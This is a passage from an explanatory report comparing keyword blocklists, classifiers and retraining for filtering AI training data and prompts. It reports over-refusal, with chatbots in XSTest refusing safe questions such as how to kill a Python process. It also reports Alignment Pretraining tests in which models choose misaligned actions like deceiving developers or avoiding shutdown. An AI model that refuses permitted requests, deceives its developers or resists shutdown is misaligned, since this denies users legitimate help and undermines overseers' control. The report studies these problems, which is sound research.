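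The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The 31% only approximates the list's precision, because some of the other groups were hate speech, which C4's makers also wanted to remove.

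The deletions also affected the vocabulary of T5, a language model trained on C4. T5's English tokens come from the filtered pages, where the listed words never appeared. T5 therefore has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Whose pages the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the list removed pages about some groups more often than others. They compared how often each of 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion appeared on deleted pages with how often it would appear there by chance. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most strongly associated with deletion.

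The researchers read samples of 50 deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. The rest, a majority in both samples, were the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

The differences between dialects were larger. The researchers used a program that estimates which variety of American English a text most resembles. It is based on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from.

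| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list includes a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence, which probably explains part of the gap. The program may also have exaggerated the gap. It was trained on tweets, so it might label a web page as African American English partly because of swear words that are common on Twitter.

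The blocklist explains only a small part of the near-absence of African American English from C4. If the list removed 42% of pages in that dialect, they would have made up about 0.11% of the corpus without it, instead of 0.07%. C4's other rules may have removed some too, since they deleted lines without closing punctuation and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

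Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web pages for training. They argued that a model would work poorly for people whose writing the list had removed, for example in translation or search. This is plausible, but they measured the list's effect only on the data and did not compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, tried the Shutterstock list on sentences that mentioned a known person in web pages from August 2024. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, compared with 3% for women and 1.6% for men from formerly colonised countries or Western ethnic minorities. Part of the difference comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation that the study's word lists and classifiers removed most often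 among Western women. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches included "dick", so it probably deleted sentences about men named Dick. A second list, compiled to find hate speech, often matched the phrase "married to".

Three trained classifiers in the same test each removed less than 1% of the mentions. The study did not check how much offensive text each method missed, so this doesn't prove that the classifiers were more accurate. The classifiers also disagreed with one another. One flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged.

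Later corpora applied keywords to web addresses and whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that scored web addresses by the listed words they contained, with more weight for worse words. This takes very little computation because the program doesn't have to read the page. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocked an entire website if too many of its pages contained banned expressions. The paper acknowledges that this filter put recall ahead of precision and blocked many harmless sites as a result.

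Such filters have become harder to audit. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now rarely publish their data-filtering programs or the results. Without the unfiltered data, an outsider can't repeat the analysis that Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

### Removing stories about misbehaving AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues reported using a blocklist to change how a model behaves. They wanted to know whether models behave worse because their training data contains so many accounts of AI behaving badly. The web has plenty of science fiction about murderous machines, as well as research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate the behavior these texts describe.

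The researchers wrote a list of 685 terms by hand. They removed any document that contained at least one of 221 terms, including "Skynet", the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and "OpenAI". Another 128 terms, such as "robot", named intelligent beings or machines. The researchers removed a document containing one of these only if it also contained one of the remaining 336 terms, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

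Requiring two terms is more precise than requiring only "robot", but the terms could appear anywhere in the document and be unrelated. The 336 terms included "goals", so a report on a football match between robots would be removed. "Transformer", the name of the design behind most language models, was enough by itself for a document to be removed, although the word also refers to a piece of electrical equipment. One removed document is a podcast transcript that consists mostly of an advertisement for a course on making professional contacts, followed by a remark about a hypothetical war with another intelligent species.

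To tune the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents, of which 230 described misbehaving AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list removed 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of a smaller collection used near the end of training. Much of the removed text was about science, software, ecology, the military or government. Catching all 230 is weak evidence of the list's recall on other documents, because the researchers had adjusted the list to catch them. Zhang and colleagues' list for image prompts had the same problem.

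The researchers then trained one model on the filtered data and compared it with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. They repeated some of the documents left after filtering so that both models trained on the same amount of text. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on a textbook |
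|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered with the blocklist | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The blocklist made a considerable difference, but adding stories in which an AI chose well made a much larger one, though the stories were only about 1% of the training data. The researchers wrote no stories for the textbook questions, so the effect wasn't just due to memorising answers. Using both was only slightly better than using the stories alone, and most of that advantage disappeared after the models were trained to follow instructions.

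The filter appears to have reduced general ability only slightly. On seven standard tests, taken after that further training, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 and the filtered one 0.48. The largest drop was from 0.33 to 0.28 on a test of handling individual letters in words, a skill with no obvious connection to the removed documents. That drop may be a chance difference between the two training runs, which the researchers could not afford to repeat. Average scores can also hide a loss in the subjects the list removed. A model might do equally well at school science and still do much worse on questions about the ethics of military AI, the subject of another removed document.

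Tice and colleagues consider their list unsuitable for training commercial models because they designed it to answer a scientific question and accepted many false positives. They also think the small gain from combining it with the added stories doesn't justify the effort and the risk of losing useful text. That seems right for this purpose, since adding good examples doesn't require deciding whether a word like "goals" belongs on a blocklist.

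### Sending the matches to a classifier

The case for filtering is stronger when the target is specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A prompt filter doesn't protect these models, because the person running the model can leave it out. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much either, since a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo that training.

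The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics. They then removed terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178, including "filoviruses" (the family that contains Ebola), "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms on the list. A classifier could then examine the flagged documents and remove only those it judged relevant.

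The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in the final stage. With the classifier, the share removed from the final stage fell to 4.96%, even though the researchers had set it to remove any document that it estimated had at least a 1.05% chance of being relevant. At a threshold of 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main data and 2.02% of the final-stage data. If the classifier was right at that threshold, only about one in nine of the documents that the list flagged in the main data was relevant.

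In tests, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. About a third of the test documents were relevant, a far higher share than on the web, but many of the others were biology papers, which are unusually easy to confuse with the target. The test therefore doesn't show the list's precision on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure that, but they expect their filters to have a high false-positive rate.

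At its cautious setting, the classifier also failed to prevent the removal of some obviously harmless documents, including a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. A higher threshold would have kept more harmless documents but might also have kept some dangerous ones.

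The researchers trained models with different combinations of the two methods and compared them with an unfiltered model. The first score in the table is the average on two sets of questions about biological threats, where guessing would give 25%. The second is the average on four tests of general knowledge and language.

| Main training data | Final-stage data | Biological threats (lower is better) | General ability (higher is better) |
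|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List only | 31.0% | 56.2% |

All the filters removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Using the list alone throughout gave the lowest score on biological threats, but the score with the classifier was at most about one percentage point higher. The list alone also lowered general ability by about half a point.

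That half point is weak evidence of a real difference. The model trained with the list in the main stage and both methods in the final stage scored almost two points higher than the unfiltered one, mainly because its score for predicting the last word of a passage rose from 47% to 54%. Removing papers on viruses is unlikely to make a model better at that, so the scores probably vary by a few points for unrelated reasons. The evidence suggests that neither method reduces general ability much, but it isn't enough to show which reduces it less.

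The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models could still use the information when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so the filter does not stop someone who already has the right document.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better for precise facts than for general tendencies such as rudeness. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, while a model can learn to be rude from almost anything. They cite other experiments in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into breaking their rules. If this explanation is right, C4's makers used their list on the kind of problem where filtering helps least. The results from *Alignment Pretraining* fit the explanation fairly well, since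 removing bad examples helped but adding good ones helped more.

### What the filter costs, and what a mistake costs

Running a keyword list first can make a much better check practical, because the list takes little computation and reduces the number of documents the check must examine. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Applying the classifier to the flagged documents took about 0.25% as much as training, and applying it to every document would have taken about 3%, assuming the same computation per document.

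That saving is modest because the classifier was small. A model with P parameters needs roughly 2 × P × D calculations to read D tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters to read all 550 billion tokens of training data, the total would be

2 × 70 billion × 550 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²²

Training the researchers' own model took about 3.1 × 10²² calculations, and this check would have taken about two and a half times as many. If the large model read only the roughly 8.5% of documents that the list flagged, the check would take about a fifth as many calculations as the training. This fraction would be somewhat higher if flagged documents are longer than average, as they were in C4.

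Counting calculations may also understate the cost of running the filter. The complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. The processors may have been idle for part of the filtering, but a company renting them by the hour would still pay for that time.

Mistakes are much more expensive to correct in training data than in a prompt filter. An operator can delete a word from a prompt filter in a minute, and the next request will get through, but deleting a word from a data filter doesn't give the existing model what it would have learned from the removed pages. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, and those models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

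A company may be able to add the missing pages in a later stage of training instead of starting again, but the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured suggests that this could be slow. That is the purpose of the filter when it removes weapons research, but it would be a serious drawback for infant care. Users can sometimes supply the missing information themselves, as the nurse could by pasting a medical article into the chat, but they first have to realise that it is missing.

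The company can reduce the damage by removing less of each document. Dangerous information may occupy only a few lines of a long text, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that deleting the whole document to remove those lines wastes much harmless text. Its method uses a trained classifier to select individual tokens to filter. A keyword filter could delete only the sentence that contains the match, though this would be less accurate. C4 would then have lost only one sentence from a page on infant care.

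There may also be less need to filter the data for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered web text with several filtered versions and found that the unfiltered text gave the best results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The filters in that study removed things like repetitive pages, not pages with listed words, so it doesn't directly test a list like C4's. But it weakens the argument for deleting a page merely because it looks like junk.

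Before training, a company can test a keyword blocklist on its data without deleting anything and check the matches in each subject and dialect. It should also keep a copy of any documents it removes. If someone later finds that the list removed pages on infant care, the company can restore them the next time it trains a model.

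## Keeping, narrowing or replacing the list

After measuring a list's errors, an operator can keep it, delete its worst entries, send its matches to a classifier, or replace it with a classifier. The operator may also be able to change the model so that it produces less prohibited content. The best choice can differ between entries.

### When an entry is worth keeping

An entry is worth keeping if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm of its mistaken blocks. Suppose that a share p of its blocks are correct, that letting a prohibited request through does m units of harm, and that refusing a legitimate one does c units. The entry does more good than harm when

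p × m > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (c + m)

The entry needs a precision of more than 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, and more than 25% if a miss is only three times as bad. Nobody can measure m and c exactly, but the formula makes the operator's judgement explicit. The list in the earlier example blocked 4,000 prohibited prompts and 19,900 legitimate ones, so defending it means claiming that a miss is at least five times as bad as a mistaken refusal. That may be true for sexual pictures of real people, but it is hard to believe for mild swearing.

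Other safeguards weaken the case for keeping an entry. If a check on the finished picture would catch 90% of the prohibited content that the entry blocks, the entry prevents only a tenth as much harm as it would alone, and the required precision rises from 10% to about 53%.

Some entries easily pass this test because hardly anyone uses the term innocently. Examples include a meaningless respelling such as "thygap" and the invented code name of an unreleased product that a company doesn't want its chatbot to reveal.

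Legal requirements can also determine whether a company keeps a list. If a court forbids a company to publish a person's name, the company has to keep the name from ever appearing, even if that inconveniences other people who share it. Matching characters does this more dependably than a classifier that estimates risk. China's national standard for generative AI includes keywords among the methods for checking what users type, so a provider there has a reason to keep a list even if its classifier is better.

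### Speed, cost and a reason for each block

A list is also much faster than a classifier, although the difference matters less than it used to. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives timings for two classifiers on an Nvidia H100 processor. ARBITER writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict and takes about 9.4 seconds per prompt. LR-Guard, which learned from ARBITER to give verdicts without writing out reasoning, takes about 70 milliseconds. In batches of 50 prompts, the average falls to 558 milliseconds for ARBITER and 25 for LR-Guard.

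At those rates, checking a million prompts would take ARBITER about six and a half days and LR-Guard about seven hours. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, ARBITER would cost roughly $465 and LR-Guard $20. A word list would cost almost nothing, but few companies that can afford to generate a million pictures would keep a bad list to save $20.

A classifier that uses less compute is not necessarily less accurate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier and a reasoning classifier on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. The small one also caught far more prohibited content when both had to keep false positives very low. Na adds that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, so the slower reasoning classifier could still be better on difficult cases.

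The image generators that Li and colleagues timed took between 2 and 62 seconds to make a picture, so nobody would notice an extra 70 milliseconds. Speed still matters in a code editor, and a cheap device without an internet connection may not be able to run a classifier.

A list also identifies the exact term that triggered each block. LR-Guard can pick out the words that make a prompt unsafe, but its F1 scores on that task ranged from 62% to 78%, and producing the explanation raised the time for a single prompt to about half a second. Knowing the exact term helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't justify the block. Telling the nurse that "breast" triggered the refusal doesn't explain why a clinic shouldn't have the diagram.

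### Sending the matches to a classifier

An operator can combine the two methods by having a classifier read only the prompts that the list flags. In the example, the list flags 23,900 of the 1,000,000 prompts. Suppose the classifier clears 90% of the legitimate prompts among them and wrongly clears 5% of the prohibited ones. The system then blocks 3,800 prohibited prompts and 1,990 legitimate ones, which raises precision from about 17% to 66%. Recall falls from 80% to 76% because the classifier lets 200 prohibited prompts through.

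Using the classifier alone would catch many of the 1,000 prohibited prompts that the list missed, but it could also wrongly flag legitimate prompts that contain no listed word. The last two rows of the table assume that the classifier catches 95% of all prohibited prompts and still wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones that contain a listed word. The two rows differ only in how often it wrongly flags the other 975,100 legitimate prompts.

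| Arrangement | Prohibited prompts blocked | Legitimate prompts blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% | 80% |
| List, then classifier | 3,800 | 1,990 | 66% | 76% |
| Classifier alone, wrongly flags 1% of other prompts | 4,750 | 11,741 | 29% | 95% |
| Classifier alone, wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts | 4,750 | 2,965 | 62% | 95% |

The best argument for keeping a list that would be indefensible by itself is that it makes high precision much easier to achieve. Only 0.5% of all prompts are prohibited, compared with 17% of the prompts that the list flags. To match the combined system's precision without the list, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one in 2,000 permitted prompts by mistake.

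The classifier alone blocks 950 more prohibited prompts, so an operator who is mainly worried about misses should probably accept the extra false positives or send them to a slower model. The 95% figure is probably too high, though, because prompts that avoid every listed word tend to be indirect, and indirect prompts are also hard for classifiers to detect.

A second check suits some entries better than others. The operator can block a few terms outright and send text containing the rest to the classifier, much as Fei and colleagues did with their 350 worst keywords. A name blocked under a court order should be among the few blocked outright, while text containing "breast" should go to the classifier.

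### Midjourney's change of system

Midjourney announced in 2023 that it was replacing its list. That March, it had banned the word "arrest" after users made fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation but finally comes to the web* notes that users could write "handcuffed" instead, and that Midjourney could not keep adding words without making its product less useful. In April, founder David Holz told The Intercept that he was testing algorithms to replace the people who reviewed the automated checks. He said the algorithms would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words.

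The new system arrived in May with version 5.1 of the image generator. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, an AI moderator quickly scanned each prompt, considering its words in context. If it flagged a prompt, the user could object, and a more powerful model would review the prompt. Because that review was expensive, Midjourney allowed 25 objections a day, not counting successful ones. Midjourney hoped to give people "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through".

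This arrangement saves money because the stronger, more expensive model reads only the prompts that users contest. But it relies on users to get mistakes corrected. If a third of wrongly blocked users object and the stronger model clears 90% of their prompts, only 30% of the wrongly blocked prompts get through. Checking every blocked prompt automatically with the same model would clear 90% of the wrongly blocked ones.

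Within a year, the company was blocking people's names again. O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, reports that a request for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands at the beach produced the message "Banned Prompt Detected", and a second attempt produced an "abuse alert". A few days earlier, users could still get a picture of Biden eating ice cream. The wording of the first message suggests a word list, but an AI moderator told to refuse the two names could have produced the same result.

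Holz described the restriction as temporary and said he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech. There was a reasonable case for it. Midjourney had 11 employees, the election was eight months away, and researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had just found that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65% of their test runs, the worst result of the four tools tested. Blocking two names is also easier than judging which pictures of a candidate might deceive voters, which is difficult even for a person. But the block also prevented users from making obvious cartoons of either man.

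It is unclear from Midjourney's current rules whether it still has a list. In its *Community Guidelines*, the company warns that it automatically blocks some text and image inputs, and that an input that gets through may still be forbidden. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, still says in its guide *Midjourney* that the company bans certain words. That could be correct, or left over from before 2023.

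One part of the current system does read words separately. Users can add "--no" to a prompt, followed by things they want to leave out of the picture. Midjourney's help page *No* explains that moderation treats "--no modern clothing" as "no modern" and "no clothing", which can trigger a nudity warning. Someone who wants a picture of ancient Rome without jeans may therefore appear to be requesting nudity. *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?*, from Midjourney's sister product niji・journey, attributes such rejections to the "AI Moderator", so they are not simply left over from the old list. Midjourney advises users to name the clothes they do want.

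### Classifiers that react to words

A classifier can make the same mistakes as a blocklist because it learns from examples. If every training text that mentions "chlorine gas" is harmful, the classifier can score well just by recognising the phrase. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls this the "keyword shortcut" and describes how to prevent it by pairing harmful texts with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary. The paper's classifier was trained on data that included 155,769 of these harmless counterparts.

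Other classifiers still judge prompts by individual words. *GLiGuard* lists false positives on harmless or figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". A classifier with this weakness makes a poor second check because it tends to be wrong about the same prompts as the list. The text classifier that wrongly flagged 38% of Li and colleagues' harmless lookalike prompts might do no better on the 19,900 legitimate prompts that the list matches. It would then leave about 7,650 of them blocked, and precision would rise only to about 33%, even if it wrongly cleared no more than 5% of the prohibited prompts.

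The method Li and colleagues published in October 2026 does much better. It compares what an image generator computes with and without the prompt at three points in the first 15 of 50 steps, and stops generation if the difference resembles known unsafe examples. For the images it stopped, this cut running time by 61% to 72%. Its false-alarm rate on the lookalike prompts was 5.27% on one generator and 8.25% on the other, where a competing method did slightly better, at 8.11%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms on such prompts remain a limitation.

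When every method was set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, their method caught between 92% and 96% of the unsafe ones on average, depending on the generator, and the text classifier caught about 25%. The 5% rate is meant for comparing methods and isn't a recommended setting for operators. On the million prompts in the example, it would mistakenly block 49,750, two and a half times as many as the keyword list does. If the same method were used only to recheck prompts that the list matched, it might leave only 1,000 to 1,600 legitimate prompts blocked.

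Chatbots can refuse harmless questions even without a separate filter. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They gave both sets to the leading models of the time and read the answers.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
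|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety instruction | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, no safety instruction | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to certain words. This explains many of the examples, but not all. Llama 2 often correctly identified a question as being about killing someone in a video game and refused anyway. GPT-4 refused mostly when asked for private details of fictional characters, which looks more like a privacy rule applied too widely. Mistral's low refusal rate without its instruction is not a reason to prefer that version, because it also answered the most dangerous questions. The makers of Llama 2 removed its original system prompt after criticism, so some over-refusal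 is almost as easy to fix as a bad list entry.

Tests of this kind now hardly distinguish between good current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models thousands of prompts from public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. Separate guard models still vary. On XSTest, Fei and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.83 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.95 for Qwen3Guard, though F1 doesn't distinguish false positives from misses.

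Individual words still affect whether a model refuses, at least in smaller models. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 20 harmless prompts that a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. To the end of each, they added one of the ten words they had measured as most likely to cause a refusal. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. The highest-ranked words on their scale were mainly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, and "bomb" ranked well below them.

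This fault differs somewhat from a keyword list's, because in nearly all the refusals the model treated the extra word as part of the request. A recipe question that ends in a sexual term is strange, and a person might hesitate over it too. The eight models in the study were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest chatbots. Still, it shows why an operator who replaces a list should test the new system on the old list's false positives before switching.

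### Removing the cause

Filters leave the model's behaviour unchanged. When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, the company tried to correct the unwanted habit at its source. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were usually used in metaphors. A single "little goblin" was harmless, but employees and users began to notice how often the word appeared.

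After GPT-5.4 made the habit worse, OpenAI found that most of the goblin mentions were in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it with a reward, an automatic score that encourages a model to give more answers like those that score well. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

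The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased in nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the pattern. The examples for GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

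OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For later models, it addressed the causes of the habit by removing the reward and filtering out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to keep the creatures out of GPT-5.5's answers, but this did not remove the habit from the model.

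As a stopgap, an instruction suits this problem better than a blocklist would. A programmer writing a fantasy game may need a class named "Goblin", and a filter that deleted the word would break the program. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again. The command removes every line of the instructions that contains "goblins", so it is also a keyword filter, but it suits the task because the user can see exactly what it will match.

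The fix also relied partly on keywords, and somebody had to check how the model used each one. Most mentions of "frog", for example, were legitimate. OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, so the evidence for the diagnosis is stronger than the evidence that the fix worked.

The same choice is more serious when an image generator adds naked patients to medical pictures. Its maker can block "gynecological" now and correct the training for the next version, but should give the block an expiry date and test the blocked prompts on each new model.

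### Token bans and retraining compared

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to stop a language model from using listed words and phrases. The lists contained clichés that models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper" and the name Elara, which Google's Gemma 3 12B used about 85,000 times as often in stories as people do in ordinary text. They tested lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns on that model and had GPT-5 grade its writing out of 100. Without any bans, the writing scored 67.8.

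Token bans damaged the writing most. The simple version in this test banned the first token of each pattern, so a ban on "catatonic" could also block other words that begin with "cat". The method was already unusable with 2,000 patterns. With 8,000, the writing score fell to 28, and the text was repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

Paech and colleagues' own sampler waits until the model has written a complete banned phrase, then returns to its start, lowers the probability of the first token and lets the model continue differently. This removed all the banned phrases and slightly improved the writing. Unlike a plain blocklist, the sampler can also apply a weaker ban, which removed about 90% of the phrases from ordinary stories but still let the model use one when the user asked for it. Going back so often reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000. Paech and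 colleagues regard these as worst cases, because few operators need lists that long.

Retraining avoids the delay. The researchers used the sampler's corrections as training examples and compared their own method, FTPO, with a standard one called DPO.

| Banned patterns | Reduction with FTPO | Writing score with FTPO | Reduction with DPO | Writing score with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
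| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

The result of retraining depends heavily on the method. FTPO left the writing about as good as before, while DPO made it clearly worse. After FTPO with 2,000 patterns, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.590 to 0.559, but with 8,000 patterns it was 0.592, so part of the drop was probably due to chance. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was easier to damage, so the researchers retrained less of it and achieved a reduction of only 66%.

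These results come from clichés in fiction, and Paech and colleagues leave suppressing toxic text to future work. Retraining also requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. Even the best result left about 8% of the banned phrases in place, which is fine for "voice barely above a whisper" but not for a name that a court has forbidden a company to publish. The company could retrain the model to make the name rare and keep a one-line output filter to catch the rest.
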